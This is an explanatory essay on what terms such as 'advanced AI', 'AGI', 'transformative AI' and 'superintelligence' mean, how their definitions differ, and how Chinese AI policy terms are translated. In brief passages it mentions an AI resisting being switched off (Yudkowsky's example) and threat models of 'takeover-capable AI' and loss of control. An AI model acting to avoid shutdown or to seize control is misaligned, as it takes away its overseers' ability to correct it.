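# "Advanced AI", "transformative AI" and "AGI": what the terms mean and how to define AI capability precisely

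## The terms and where they came from

"Advanced AI" loosely means artificial intelligence much more powerful than the AI that exists when someone uses the phrase. AISafety.info, a website that explains the risks of AI to newcomers, gives roughly this definition and notes that people sometimes use the term as a "loose placeholder" for other concepts. The main ones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI and superintelligence. AGI usually means AI with at least human-level competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Writers on the future of AI often use these terms interchangeably, though different people coined them for quite different purposes.

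A placeholder term such as "advanced AI" stands for a kind of system that the speaker has not specified. "Tall" has no sharp boundary, but it clearly refers to height. "Advanced" is vaguer because it does not specify what to measure, which could be skill at mathematics, the ability to work unsupervised, the number of jobs a system could do or the damage it could cause. The meaning also depends on when the term is used. In 2019 the most advanced language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, could not reliably produce a coherent paragraph and could not always count to ten, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). "AI much more powerful than current AI" therefore included the chatbots of 2024 when someone used the phrase in 2019, but meant something beyond them when someone used it in 2024.

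### Strong AI, AGI and superintelligence

"Strong AI", the oldest of the terms, originally named a view about what computer simulations of thinking amount to, not a level of ability. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), where he contrasted the strong view with a "weak" or "cautious" one. On the weak view, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more rigorously. On the strong view, which Searle set out to attack, a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. This distinction doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. A program could outdo every living mathematician without settling Searle's question of whether it understands any mathematics.

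People used "strong AI" to mean a level of performance anyway. According to AISafety.info, the term is more or less interchangeable with AGI or human-level AI outside philosophy. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a survey of the field's vocabulary for the Institute for Law & AI, cites a definition of strong AI as the combination of AGI and superintelligence.

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects molecule by molecule. American military planners were then warning of new "global peer competitors" between 2005 and 2025, and Gubrud argued that nanotechnology and AGI had implications far beyond the "revolution in military affairs" that the Pentagon had in mind. *AGI*, by the AI evaluation organisation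 METR, quotes his definition in full. It sets three conditions. The system must be at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, it must be able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and it must be able to take over from a human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The third condition matters most, because it depends on whether a general or a factory owner could put the machine in a person's place, which is what a student of military power would want to know. Later definitions mostly dropped the comparison with the brain.

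Hardly anyone adopted the term. Two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, came up with it again in the early 2000s, when Goertzel needed a title for a book of papers and Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it. They used "general" to distinguish their goal from "narrow AI", which most of their field was working on and which meant programs that perform one specific task, such as playing chess, or a few very similar ones. The term described a research programme and didn't specify how well a system had to perform the tasks it could do.

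People disagree about whether generality alone makes a system an AGI. AISafety.info reports that some people call DeepMind's Gato an AGI because a single model solves many tasks, but most people reserve the term for systems with at least human-level general competence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said he regrets that the field strengthened its commitment to the term "AGI", according to a remark that a reader posted under *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for people who speak to policymakers. Sutskever complained that the term stresses generality above everything else. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was general, but nobody felt comfortable calling it AGI because people wanted human-level competence.

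OpenAI's 2018 charter had already shifted the emphasis from breadth to work, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither a chess program nor a brilliant conversational system that needs constant supervision meets that definition. Maas lists about twenty other definitions of AGI based on the tasks a system can perform. They range in strength from a system that handles many different tasks at a "satisfactory level of performance" to an autonomous agent that can do essentially anything a human can, in no more time than the human would need. Such different definitions help explain why, as Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* complains, some experts place AGI decades away while others hold that it has already arrived.

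The usual meaning of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the late 1990s, when asking how soon superintelligence might exist, he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it slightly differently, as any intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This version refers to humans in general rather than the best human brains, and it leaves open which domains are of interest. The term's meaning has still been more stable than that of "AGI", although some officials now use it much more loosely. AISafety.info calls superintelligence by far the highest bar of the group, but cautions that AI might clear it soon after the lower ones if AI systems begin to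 improve themselves.

### Terms for surveys, grants and laws

Researchers have defined "human-level AI" in different ways. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, tied it to common sense. For him, a human-level system copes with situations in which the known facts are incomplete and nobody can say in advance which facts will matter. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, another of the field's founders, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". An AI program passes this test if it could at least potentially automate economically important jobs completely. Maas also quotes a definition that distinguishes AI that can do what a human does at any cost and speed from AI that can replace a human, which has to be as cheap as one. The first kind could come long before the second.

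Researchers surveying experts needed a more precise term, because forecast dates can't be compared when each respondent imagines a different machine. Vincent Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A later and much-cited survey by Katja Grace and colleagues kept the name but used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines had to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This changed the comparison from a typical person to, in effect, whoever does the job now. Some writers also read HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence". One of the definitions in Maas's list covers everything from the next generation of AI systems up to AGI, and notes that people often use the term interchangeably with "advanced AI".

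Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a foundation then working out how much attention the risks of AI deserved. He defined it as potential future AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition specifies an effect on the world but not the kind of system that causes it, so many narrow systems acting together could qualify without anything that resembles AGI. That was a sensible choice for a funder, which had to judge the size of the stakes before anyone knew which capability would matter most. But *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* notes that Karnofsky's wording doesn't settle which transitions count or what makes two of them comparable. Some later writers define the term by a rate of economic growth instead. One of the practitioners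 quoted in the paper complains that people use the term sometimes for a particular AI system and sometimes for a general state of the world.

Two years after Karnofsky, the political scientist Allan Dafoe deliberately set a lower threshold in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda written at Oxford. He defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. His definition excludes the mundane reorganisation of industries, and he used a separate term, "revolutionary impacts", for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He acknowledged that a wider concept would connect his field with the larger conversation about AI, most of which isn't about revolutions, but might also draw attention away from the impacts that matter most. He also argued that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people,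 so a researcher who watches only for revolutions may miss how they begin. A claim about "transformative AI" may therefore concern changes as large as the industrial revolution or much smaller ones, depending on which definition the speaker follows.

"General-purpose AI" is a regulator's term. The European Union's AI Act originally sorted AI systems by their intended use, a scheme poorly suited to systems with no particular intended use. A 2023 draft therefore defined a general-purpose AI system as one that people can use and adapt for many purposes that its makers did not specifically design it for. This definition does not depend on any comparison with humans, so GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and a future AGI would both qualify.

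"Frontier AI" became common in 2023 and soon had two meanings. In the simpler one, frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it but has long since ceased to be one. In an influential 2023 paper on regulation, Markus Anderljung and colleagues used the phrase for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A model that meets this definition still meets it after better models appear. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with the EU's draft law, so the vocabulary grew partly because people avoided terms that others were using. Connotations also influenced the choice of terms. "Frontier" is well received in Washington, according to *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, though one person consulted for it associated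 the word with American expansion and colonialism. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) named their industry body the Frontier Model Forum, and the British government made "frontier AI" the central term of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

### "Advanced AI" as a phrase

Karnofsky's 2016 essay on transformative AI, one of the more careful terms, also used the loose term "advanced artificial intelligence" in its title. At about the same time Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), was trying to work out what "advanced" meant. He called AI sufficiently advanced if it was powerful enough for alignment problems to arise. AI could be that powerful in many ways, and he concluded that no neat set of necessary and sufficient conditions would capture them all. Instead, he listed properties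 and asked which ones a given danger requires. To resist being switched off, for example, a system would need to know that it has an off-switch, understand that being switched off would hinder its goals, and plan accordingly. It would not need unrelated skills, such as writing good poetry. On this approach "advanced" has a different threshold for each danger. This is probably the most useful analysis of the word, though few of the people who use it have followed him.

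The definition of "advanced AI" that later writers cite most readily is in a footnote to Dafoe's 2018 research agenda. The term, Dafoe writes, "gestures towards" systems "substantially more capable (and dangerous) than existing (2018) systems", without necessarily implying the kind of generality that "AGI" implies. This openly loose wording let him discuss dangerous AI without betting on whether one system would do everything. But the year makes the definition more precise than it looks. Against a 2018 baseline, any leading chatbot of today is advanced AI. Maas quotes the definition with an ellipsis in place of the year. Without the year, the baseline moves forward with every new model, so today's leading chatbots no longer qualify.

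*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which proposes four kinds of international body and includes Dafoe among its authors, restored the generality that he had left out five years earlier. It also defines "advanced AI" in a footnote, as "systems that are highly capable and general purpose". An AI that designed pathogens superbly and did nothing else would be advanced AI under the 2018 footnote but not under the 2023 one. Ho and colleagues do not specify how capable "highly capable" is, and they use "advanced", "frontier", "cutting-edge" and "powerful" AI interchangeably. For example, their proposed Commission on *Frontier* AI would build consensus about the risks of *advanced* AI.

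Governments adopted the phrase in the same year. Through its Hiroshima Process, the Group of Seven issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The countries at the British summit agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the institutions paper, chaired the report.

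The phrase "advanced AI" was too vague to set the scope of that report. The interim version of May 2024, to which 75 experts contributed, has "the Safety of Advanced AI" in its title, but its introduction limits the scope to general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio and his co-writers narrow this further to systems at least as capable as the best of the day, and they name GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, so readers can apply the limit. They also warn against confusing general-purpose AI with AGI, since general-purpose AI is "a much weaker concept". For example, they count a model as general-purpose even if it performs many different tasks within structural biology and none outside it. The same introduction defines AI itself as "advanced machine-based systems", which, taken literally, makes all AI advanced.

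By January 2025 the title had changed to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), with the old name kept only as a subtitle. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, does not have "advanced" on its cover. The phrase "advanced AI" still appears in the forewords, the disclaimer and the statement of the project's purpose, but the writers use "general-purpose AI" when they have to say what they studied. This seems reasonable, because "advanced AI" works well for introducing the subject to ministers but doesn't define its scope clearly.

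Specialists still like the term "advanced AI". *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* recommends it as the default with a general audience because it is neutral and free of jargon, but warns that speakers will need to explain which systems count. The experts quoted there disagree about this. One reserves the phrase for systems significantly more sophisticated than today's. Another applies it to systems that are ahead of nearly all others at the time, so some systems always qualify. In his work on the risk that AI systems might seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "advanced" for AI that is more powerful than humans at important tasks, which compares AI with people rather than with other AI systems.

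Maas counted 101 definitions of 69 terms in use by 2023. He sorts them by whether they rest on a system's form, the route to building it, its effect on society or its dangerous capabilities. He uses "advanced AI" both as the name of the entire field under review and as one of the 69 terms, which he lists among the hazardous systems near "rogue AI" and "runaway AI". Many of the other terms are obscure, such as "WIDGET" (Wildly Intelligent Device for Generalized Expertise and Technical Skills), so the count overstates the confusion that a reader of the news will meet. Maas does not recommend particular terms because he thinks different terms suit different purposes.

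### Jagged capability

Present AI systems have *jagged* capability, meaning that the same system is far better than most people at some tasks and worse than most people at others. Several of these terms compare a machine with people as if the comparison had a single answer, but for present systems the answer depends on the task. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, leading systems had by February 2026 reached gold-medal standard on the questions of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school-age mathematicians, but leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

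Anyone who can win an olympiad medal can also count the apples in a photograph, but an AI system's high score on a hard task is weak evidence that it can do an easy one. Developers find and fix particular weaknesses, so any example goes out of date, and this one may do so soon. Such uneven abilities matter for defining AGI because a system can meet "outperforms humans at most tasks" while failing "matches humans at every task", and both phrases appear in accounts of what AGI is.

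A jagged profile also means that AI may never go through a stage of being about as capable as a person before it becomes superintelligent. AISafety.info expects that AI will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it is at least human-level at all of them. If so, AI will already exceed human ability overall by the time its last weak skill reaches human level.

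## Working out what a claim about "advanced AI" refers to

A jagged system can meet one definition of AGI and fail another, so a reader can't tell what a claim such as "AGI is five years away" means without knowing which definition the speaker has in mind. Even a single scheme can support both the claim that AGI exists and the claim that it doesn't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, gives the example of the "Levels of AGI" that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. They classed the leading language models as "Emerging AGI", the first level, but the level that matches what most people had meant by AGI is "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached.

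Speakers often don't define the term, but a reader may be able to infer their definition from context. Shannon Vallor, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told a conference in 2025 that people should stop asking whether a machine is intelligent and ask "what exactly does the machine do?" (The Irish Times, *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work*, 2025). Six narrower questions make that advice easier to follow.

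### Six questions to ask of a claim

1. What does the claim measure? It could be ability (what a system can do), economic effect or danger.
2. Over which tasks? Deep Blue at chess and AlphaFold at predicting protein structures were both far beyond human level, as Taipei Times (2025) points out, but each at only one task. A claim about "all tasks" may or may not include physical ones.
3. Compared with whom? The human comparison group could be the median adult, a skilled professional, the best expert or humanity working together.
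4. On what share of the tasks? For a jagged system, years may separate "most" from "all".
5. How reliably, and at what cost? A system that gets a job right half the time, or costs more than the worker, can do the job in a demonstration and still replace nobody.
6. What must have happened? The system may only have to exist in a laboratory, or people may have to be using it widely, or society may have to have changed already.

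When a speaker leaves part of their meaning unspecified, the best clue is usually the consequences they predict. Someone who says that AGI will put most people out of work must mean a system that is cheap, reliable and widely deployed, even if they define AGI by test scores. If there are no such clues, it is safer to state the weakest and strongest versions of the claim and check whether both are believable than to pick one.

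The same questions can be asked of published definitions. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, lists six definitions of AGI in a 2026 essay, including two from OpenAI. One is the charter's test of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and the other is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Toner also quotes Google DeepMind ("AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks") and the AI researcher François Chollet, who requires a system to "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data". Under METR's own definition, AGI "automates the vast majority of non-physical work" to an expert's standard, including on complex projects that take months.

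| | OpenAI's charter | OpenAI, elsewhere | Google DeepMind | Chollet | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Performance at work | Intelligence | Ability | Ability to learn | Automation of work |
| Tasks | Economically valuable work | Not stated | Cognitive tasks | Skills outside the training data | Non-physical work, including months-long projects |
| Compared with | "Humans" | "Humans" | "Humans" | Nobody | Experts |
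| Share of tasks | Most | "Generally" | Most | Not stated | The vast majority |
| Reliability and cost | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Learning must be efficient | Expert standard; cost not stated |
| What must have happened | Unclear | The system exists | The system exists | The system exists | Unclear |

The same system could meet one of OpenAI's two definitions and fail the other. A model that is smarter than nearly everyone but needs constant supervision could be "generally smarter than humans" without being "highly autonomous", as the charter requires. Economically valuable work includes nursing and bricklaying, so a system without a body might meet DeepMind's definition and fail the charter's. A system that learns quickly but knows very little could meet Chollet's definition, while a model that knows a great deal but can't learn anything new could fail it. DeepMind's chief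 executive, Demis Hassabis, wants a system to exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", whereas the company's definition says "most".

Each "unclear" entry comes from a single verb, such as "automates", which could mean that a system is able to do the work or that it is already doing it. Three of the five definitions compare the system with "humans" without specifying which humans, although beating a good lawyer at law is much harder than beating the median adult. None of the five gives a price or an error rate.

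### Toner's case against "AGI"

Toner thinks people should stop using the term "AGI". She accepts vague words, such as "love" and "justice", as long as they point the listener in roughly the right direction, and "AGI" once did. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of many related ideas. In the early 2000s, when working AI was narrow, all of these ideas were far away in the same direction, so it made no difference which one a speaker meant.

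The term "AGI" covered many properties from the start. Goertzel's definition, included in Jasmine Sun's collection *agi (disambiguation)*, lists "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve complex problems in many contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built. As long as no program came close to any of these, nobody had to decide which were essential.

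People could also assume that the parts of AGI would arrive together. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a human, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But progress has been jagged, and the best systems now meet some people's definitions while falling well short of others', so the term no longer indicates a direction. One listener imagines o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, using tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. Toner would have retired the term as early as 2022, when ChatGPT turned out to be clearly general and clearly not human-level in most ways. Instead, she notes, people adopted "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and insisted that it was a totally different thing.

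Her argument depends on long gaps between the dates when AI meets each definition. If AI met all of them within a few months, the confusion would be brief and do little harm. The evidence so far supports her. She cites serious people who said that AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, and others who still put it a decade or more away. Since they can all try the same models, they are probably disagreeing about the word at least as much as about the models.

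Some researchers reply that nobody should give up a useful distinction just because others have weakened it to generate hype. Companies that want to build a machine with the full range of human abilities have a different goal from companies that make image generators, and "AGI" is the name for that goal. Using the word doesn't prevent anyone from also discussing specific capabilities. I think this reply succeeds for statements about what someone is trying to build.

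A listener who hears "OpenAI is trying to build AGI" understands roughly what the company is after. But the term is useful there because it distinguishes general systems from narrow ones, and hardly anyone disputes that the leading models are general. People disagree about how good a general system has to be to count as AGI, and the contrast with narrow AI doesn't settle that.

Defending the old meaning is also hard when the organisations that use the term most have reasons to prefer different ones. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use working definitions that suit their own plans and accounts of the risks. Readers may not notice the differences, because a familiar term seems to have an agreed meaning. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls this the "illusion of consensus".

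The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they call the many definitions "a symptom, not the disease". They argue that people care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world but have to define it by a system's properties, which are only weakly linked to those effects. If they are right, people wouldn't know what effects to expect even if everyone agreed on a definition.

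This is also a problem for Toner's replacements. She advises anyone who predicts a sudden change to name the milestone that would cause it, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, AI as adaptable as a human worker, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Someone who names one of these milestones still has to argue that it would have the predicted effect, but readers can at least see which argument to ask for.

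### What goes wrong when one term replaces another

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticises the habit of treating AGI and superintelligence as interchangeable. The habit causes trouble when someone takes a statement that is true of one and applies it to the other.

A date predicted for one kind of AI can be mistaken for a forecast of another. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) contrasts the cautious expectations of Chinese technology leaders for AGI with the "shockingly fast timelines" of their American counterparts. Its American examples are Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who predicted the full automation of most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Neither prediction, as Chan reports them, mentions AGI. Suleyman's comes fairly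 close to the charter's definition, but Amodei's could come true with AI that is still well below the level of experienced professionals. Chan's contrast may well be right, but listing both dates as AGI forecasts would misreport at least one of them.

Arguments about risk can also shift from one kind of AI to another. In January 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. The editor's note describes AGI as intelligence on a par with humans'. To warn about losing control of AI, Rong and Hu cite a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that he has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They also cite research teams who doubt that people could supervise superintelligent AI. Both points concern machines smarter than people,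 so they don't apply to a machine that is only our equal. Rong and Hu partly address this by adding that AGI may one day surpass humans. But they also call large language models "a representative form of AGI", so a hasty reader could apply a worry about superintelligence to a chatbot.

Another mistake is to treat a term whose reference changes over time as if it named a fixed level of capability. In 2018 China's leader, Xi Jinping, urged scientists to venture into the uncharted zones of AI's "frontiers". Matthew Johnson, in Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), writes that "frontier" in the Communist Party's vocabulary "has always encompassed AGI models", and concludes that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". But the frontier is wherever the best current work is, and in 2018 that work was far from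 human-level AI. A government could aim for the frontier indefinitely without committing itself to AGI.

People also confuse a system's abilities with a state of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor find this confusion in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whether AI does this depends on employers, regulators and hospitals at least as much as on the AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a "category error" to test for it in a laboratory. For example, however able a system is, it can't do a medical researcher's job if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people, and they think society should refuse. OpenAI could answer that "outperform" means "would outperform if allowed to". The definition would then be about a system again, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can simulate real workplaces well enough to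 test it.

The confusion is clearer in a proposal to define AGI as 10% growth in the world economy, which METR attributes to Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. The same model would fail this test one year and pass it a few years later, once enough businesses had adopted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that Amodei's description of "powerful AI" starts with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, but then includes ordering materials and giving people directions, which they regard as power that people choose to grant. Ability and power are harder to separate than they suggest, because a capable enough system might obtain access that nobody granted it. But readers should still notice when a claim about what AI can do becomes a claim about what people will let it do.

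All these slips are hard to spot because the word stays the same while its meaning changes. Consider a short argument:

1. AGI has existed since April 2025.
2. Once AGI exists, AI will soon improve itself until it is superintelligent.
3. Therefore superintelligence is coming soon.

The argument looks valid, and there are people who believe each premise. The economist Tyler Cowen and others greeted o3 as AGI, and many writers expect AGI to train ever more capable successors. But the first premise is plausible only if "AGI" means something like a system that outperforms ordinary people at a wide variety of tasks. The second needs a system that can do AI research without human help. With those definitions written in, the argument reads:

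1. A system that outperforms ordinary people at a wide variety of tasks has existed since April 2025.
2. Once a system can do AI research without human help, AI will soon improve itself until it is superintelligent.
3. Therefore superintelligence is coming soon.

The premises no longer have a term in common, so the conclusion doesn't follow. To repair the argument, someone would have to show that o3 could do AI research by itself, or use the stronger definition throughout and give the first premise a later date. The second premise is also open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect computing costs and the slow collection of real-world data to hold back self-improvement, though they admit they could be wrong. Superintelligence may still be coming soon, but this argument gives no reason to think so.

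### "Superintelligence" has the same problem

Toner suggests "superintelligence" for anyone who needs a single word for AI far beyond today's. She grants that this term is vague too, but thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for a vague term to refer to it well enough, as AGI was 20 years ago.

Researchers who work on AI risk find the word "superintelligence" too broad. It covers everything above human intelligence, from a chatbot a few generations from now that is somewhat better than the best experts to a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical AI running on a computer the size of a gas giant. Whether people could control a superintelligence may well depend on which kind it is. People also differ on the human comparison, with some meaning a machine smarter than any individual and others meaning one smarter than humanity as a whole.

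Some writers have therefore started to say "overwhelming superintelligence" when they mean AI that could outthink all of humanity. They chose an awkward name on purpose, because people are less likely to borrow it than a simple one to describe a model that excels at some coding tasks and fails at others.

One objection to the new name is that researchers should keep the established meaning of "superintelligence", a word nobody applied to Deep Blue, and not adjust their vocabulary to marketing. A more awkward objection is that whether an AI can overwhelm humanity depends on humanity's defences as well as on the AI's intelligence, so a less intelligent system might succeed against an unprepared world. "Overwhelming" then describes a relation between a system and its surroundings, and the new name brings back the confusion between a system and a state of the world.

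An alternative term, "takeover-capable AI", at least names the danger directly. It doesn't imply that the AI must be a superintelligence. That seems right, since human conquerors have seized large parts of the world without being vastly cleverer than the people they ruled. None of these terms specifies whether copies of a system should be assessed separately or together. A great many copies of a moderately superhuman system, working closely together, might be better thought of as one far more powerful system, even if a single copy might pose little threat.

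Despite this, Toner's advice still works for now, because a listener who hears "superintelligence" still thinks of something well beyond current models. That may not last long. A reader commenting on her essay reports that misleading definitions of superintelligence are already appearing, and jagged systems will meet the weaker definitions first, as they did with AGI. Toner also reports a complaint from Ajeya Cotra, who researches the future of AI, that people interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in very different ways. Toner therefore recommends that people who expect radical change use concrete milestones, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. These are much harder to misunderstand, but they describe the world and don't specify what kind of AI would bring them about.

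### The Chinese term for AGI

The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and translators use both. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "general purpose AI" in *Song-Chun Zhu*, its translation of an interview with a leading Beijing researcher. According to the translator's note, Chinese writers usually mean AI that is broadly capable, not AI that resembles human cognition. Heide notes a third rendering in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, "general artificial intelligence", which keeps the ambiguity in English.

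A single translation can render nearly the same Chinese phrase in two ways. CSIS, a Washington think tank, published an English translation of a speech by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. In it, Wu says that ChatGPT has hastened the era of "general artificial intelligence" and that "general-purpose AI technologies" will reshape production. The two Chinese phrases differ by a single character meaning "type", but an English reader could easily suppose that Wu was discussing two technologies.

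Two other specialists at the Georgetown centre, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, think the ambiguity doesn't matter. They told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that Pei Wang, a colleague of Goertzel's, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept as AGI. Goertzel preferred its word order, but feared that people would misconstrue the acronym "GAI". After studying thousands of Chinese documents, Hannas and Chang find that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. This is good evidence about the phrase's origin and about documents that include "AGI", but weaker evidence about official plans that don't, because a ministry may not mean the same thing by the phrase as Wang did.

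A statement from April 2023 shows how much the choice of translation can matter. The Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, called for attaching importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Jiang and Feng reported this in the *South China Morning Post* as a statement about AGI, "a more powerful version of current AI technologies". The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the phrase as "general artificial intelligence", but its commentary in *Xi Talks AGI* said that "AGI" had apparently appeared for the first time in a statement attributed to Xi.

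A few months later *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, explained the term. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (2025) stages a debate about China's intentions, in which the sceptic takes the explanation to mean systems that can do multiple tasks, not AI that could outthink people. The passage, which Chan quotes, does contrast general AI with specialised AI built for particular tasks. But it also equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes it as generalising in a human-like way and solving new problems creatively. That is more than being usable for many tasks, though the passage doesn't set a level of performance that a system would have to reach.

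Johnson's Jamestown article is the most prominent example of reading the phrase as AGI throughout. In June 2025 China's industry ministry directed officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models", and Johnson took this as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. But the contrast with industry-specific models suggests that the ministry meant general-purpose AI. Johnson also found "AGI-linked targets" in the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, but Chan finds no direct reference to AGI there. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* judges that much of Johnson's evidence fits the general-purpose reading better.

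The same thing happened on a smaller scale in March 2026, when China's new five-year plan promised to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, said it was odd that a 140-page document gave less than half a sentence to the most important invention in history, and suggested that the officials didn't understand what they had written. A reader replied that the phrase had been in Chinese plans since 2017 and might be better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The poster agreed that this "certainly changes things". That translation is also a simpler explanation for why the plan mentioned the subject so briefly.

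Professional analysts read the plan the same way the post's author did at first. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the 2017 national AI plan contains the same six characters, so anyone who thinks they mean AGI in the 2026 plan needs a reason to think they meant something else in the earlier one.

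Dismissing every Chinese mention of AGI as a translation error is the opposite mistake. Rong and Hu spell out the Chinese term once, then use the English letters "AGI" for the rest of their article. Their translator takes this as a sign that they mean the transformative kind. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, also used the English letters when he said "Our destination is AGI". Readers still can't tell from the letters which definition of AGI a speaker has in mind. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has described AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and, on another occasion, as one able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities.

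Misreadings matter here because American officials cite Chinese ambitions as a reason to hurry. In November 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan told a House committee that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Spending is often a better guide to such goals than the disputed phrase. According to ChinaTalk, when China's industry ministry made *tongyong rengong zhineng* a focus of a funding round, it listed the field alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

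## Deciding whether a loose term will do

Several people deliberately use the term "advanced AI" even though they know how ambiguous it is. Their reasons deserve an answer before anyone rejects all loose terms because of the misreadings they cause.

### Reasons to leave a term loose

The alternatives to "advanced AI" can put listeners off before they hear a definition. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* says that many people think "AGI" and "superintelligence" sound like science fiction, that some critics regard "AGI" as marketing hype, and that "transformative AI" is jargon. "Advanced AI" avoids these problems. Even "powerful AI", which means nearly the same thing, might sound more exciting or more frightening, and the guide suggests this could encourage racing, increase support for safeguards, or both. These claims are based on the impressions of one writer and a few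 colleagues rather than measurements.

One practitioner quoted in the guide has a more substantial reason. They are wary of language that suggests "a discrete and identifiable threshold" at which the risks of AI turn catastrophic, so they prefer "risks from increasingly advanced AI systems" to "risks from AGI". Jagged capability supports this view, because a system might be able to help with a serious cyberattack long before it could do an accountant's job. Anyone who waited for AGI before worrying would then be too late. The drawback is that "increasingly advanced" doesn't specify a point at which to act.

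Another practitioner says "potential future AI systems" when the discussion excludes today's models. The phrase doesn't specify what the systems can do, but it makes clear that they don't exist yet, which is often all a listener needs to know.

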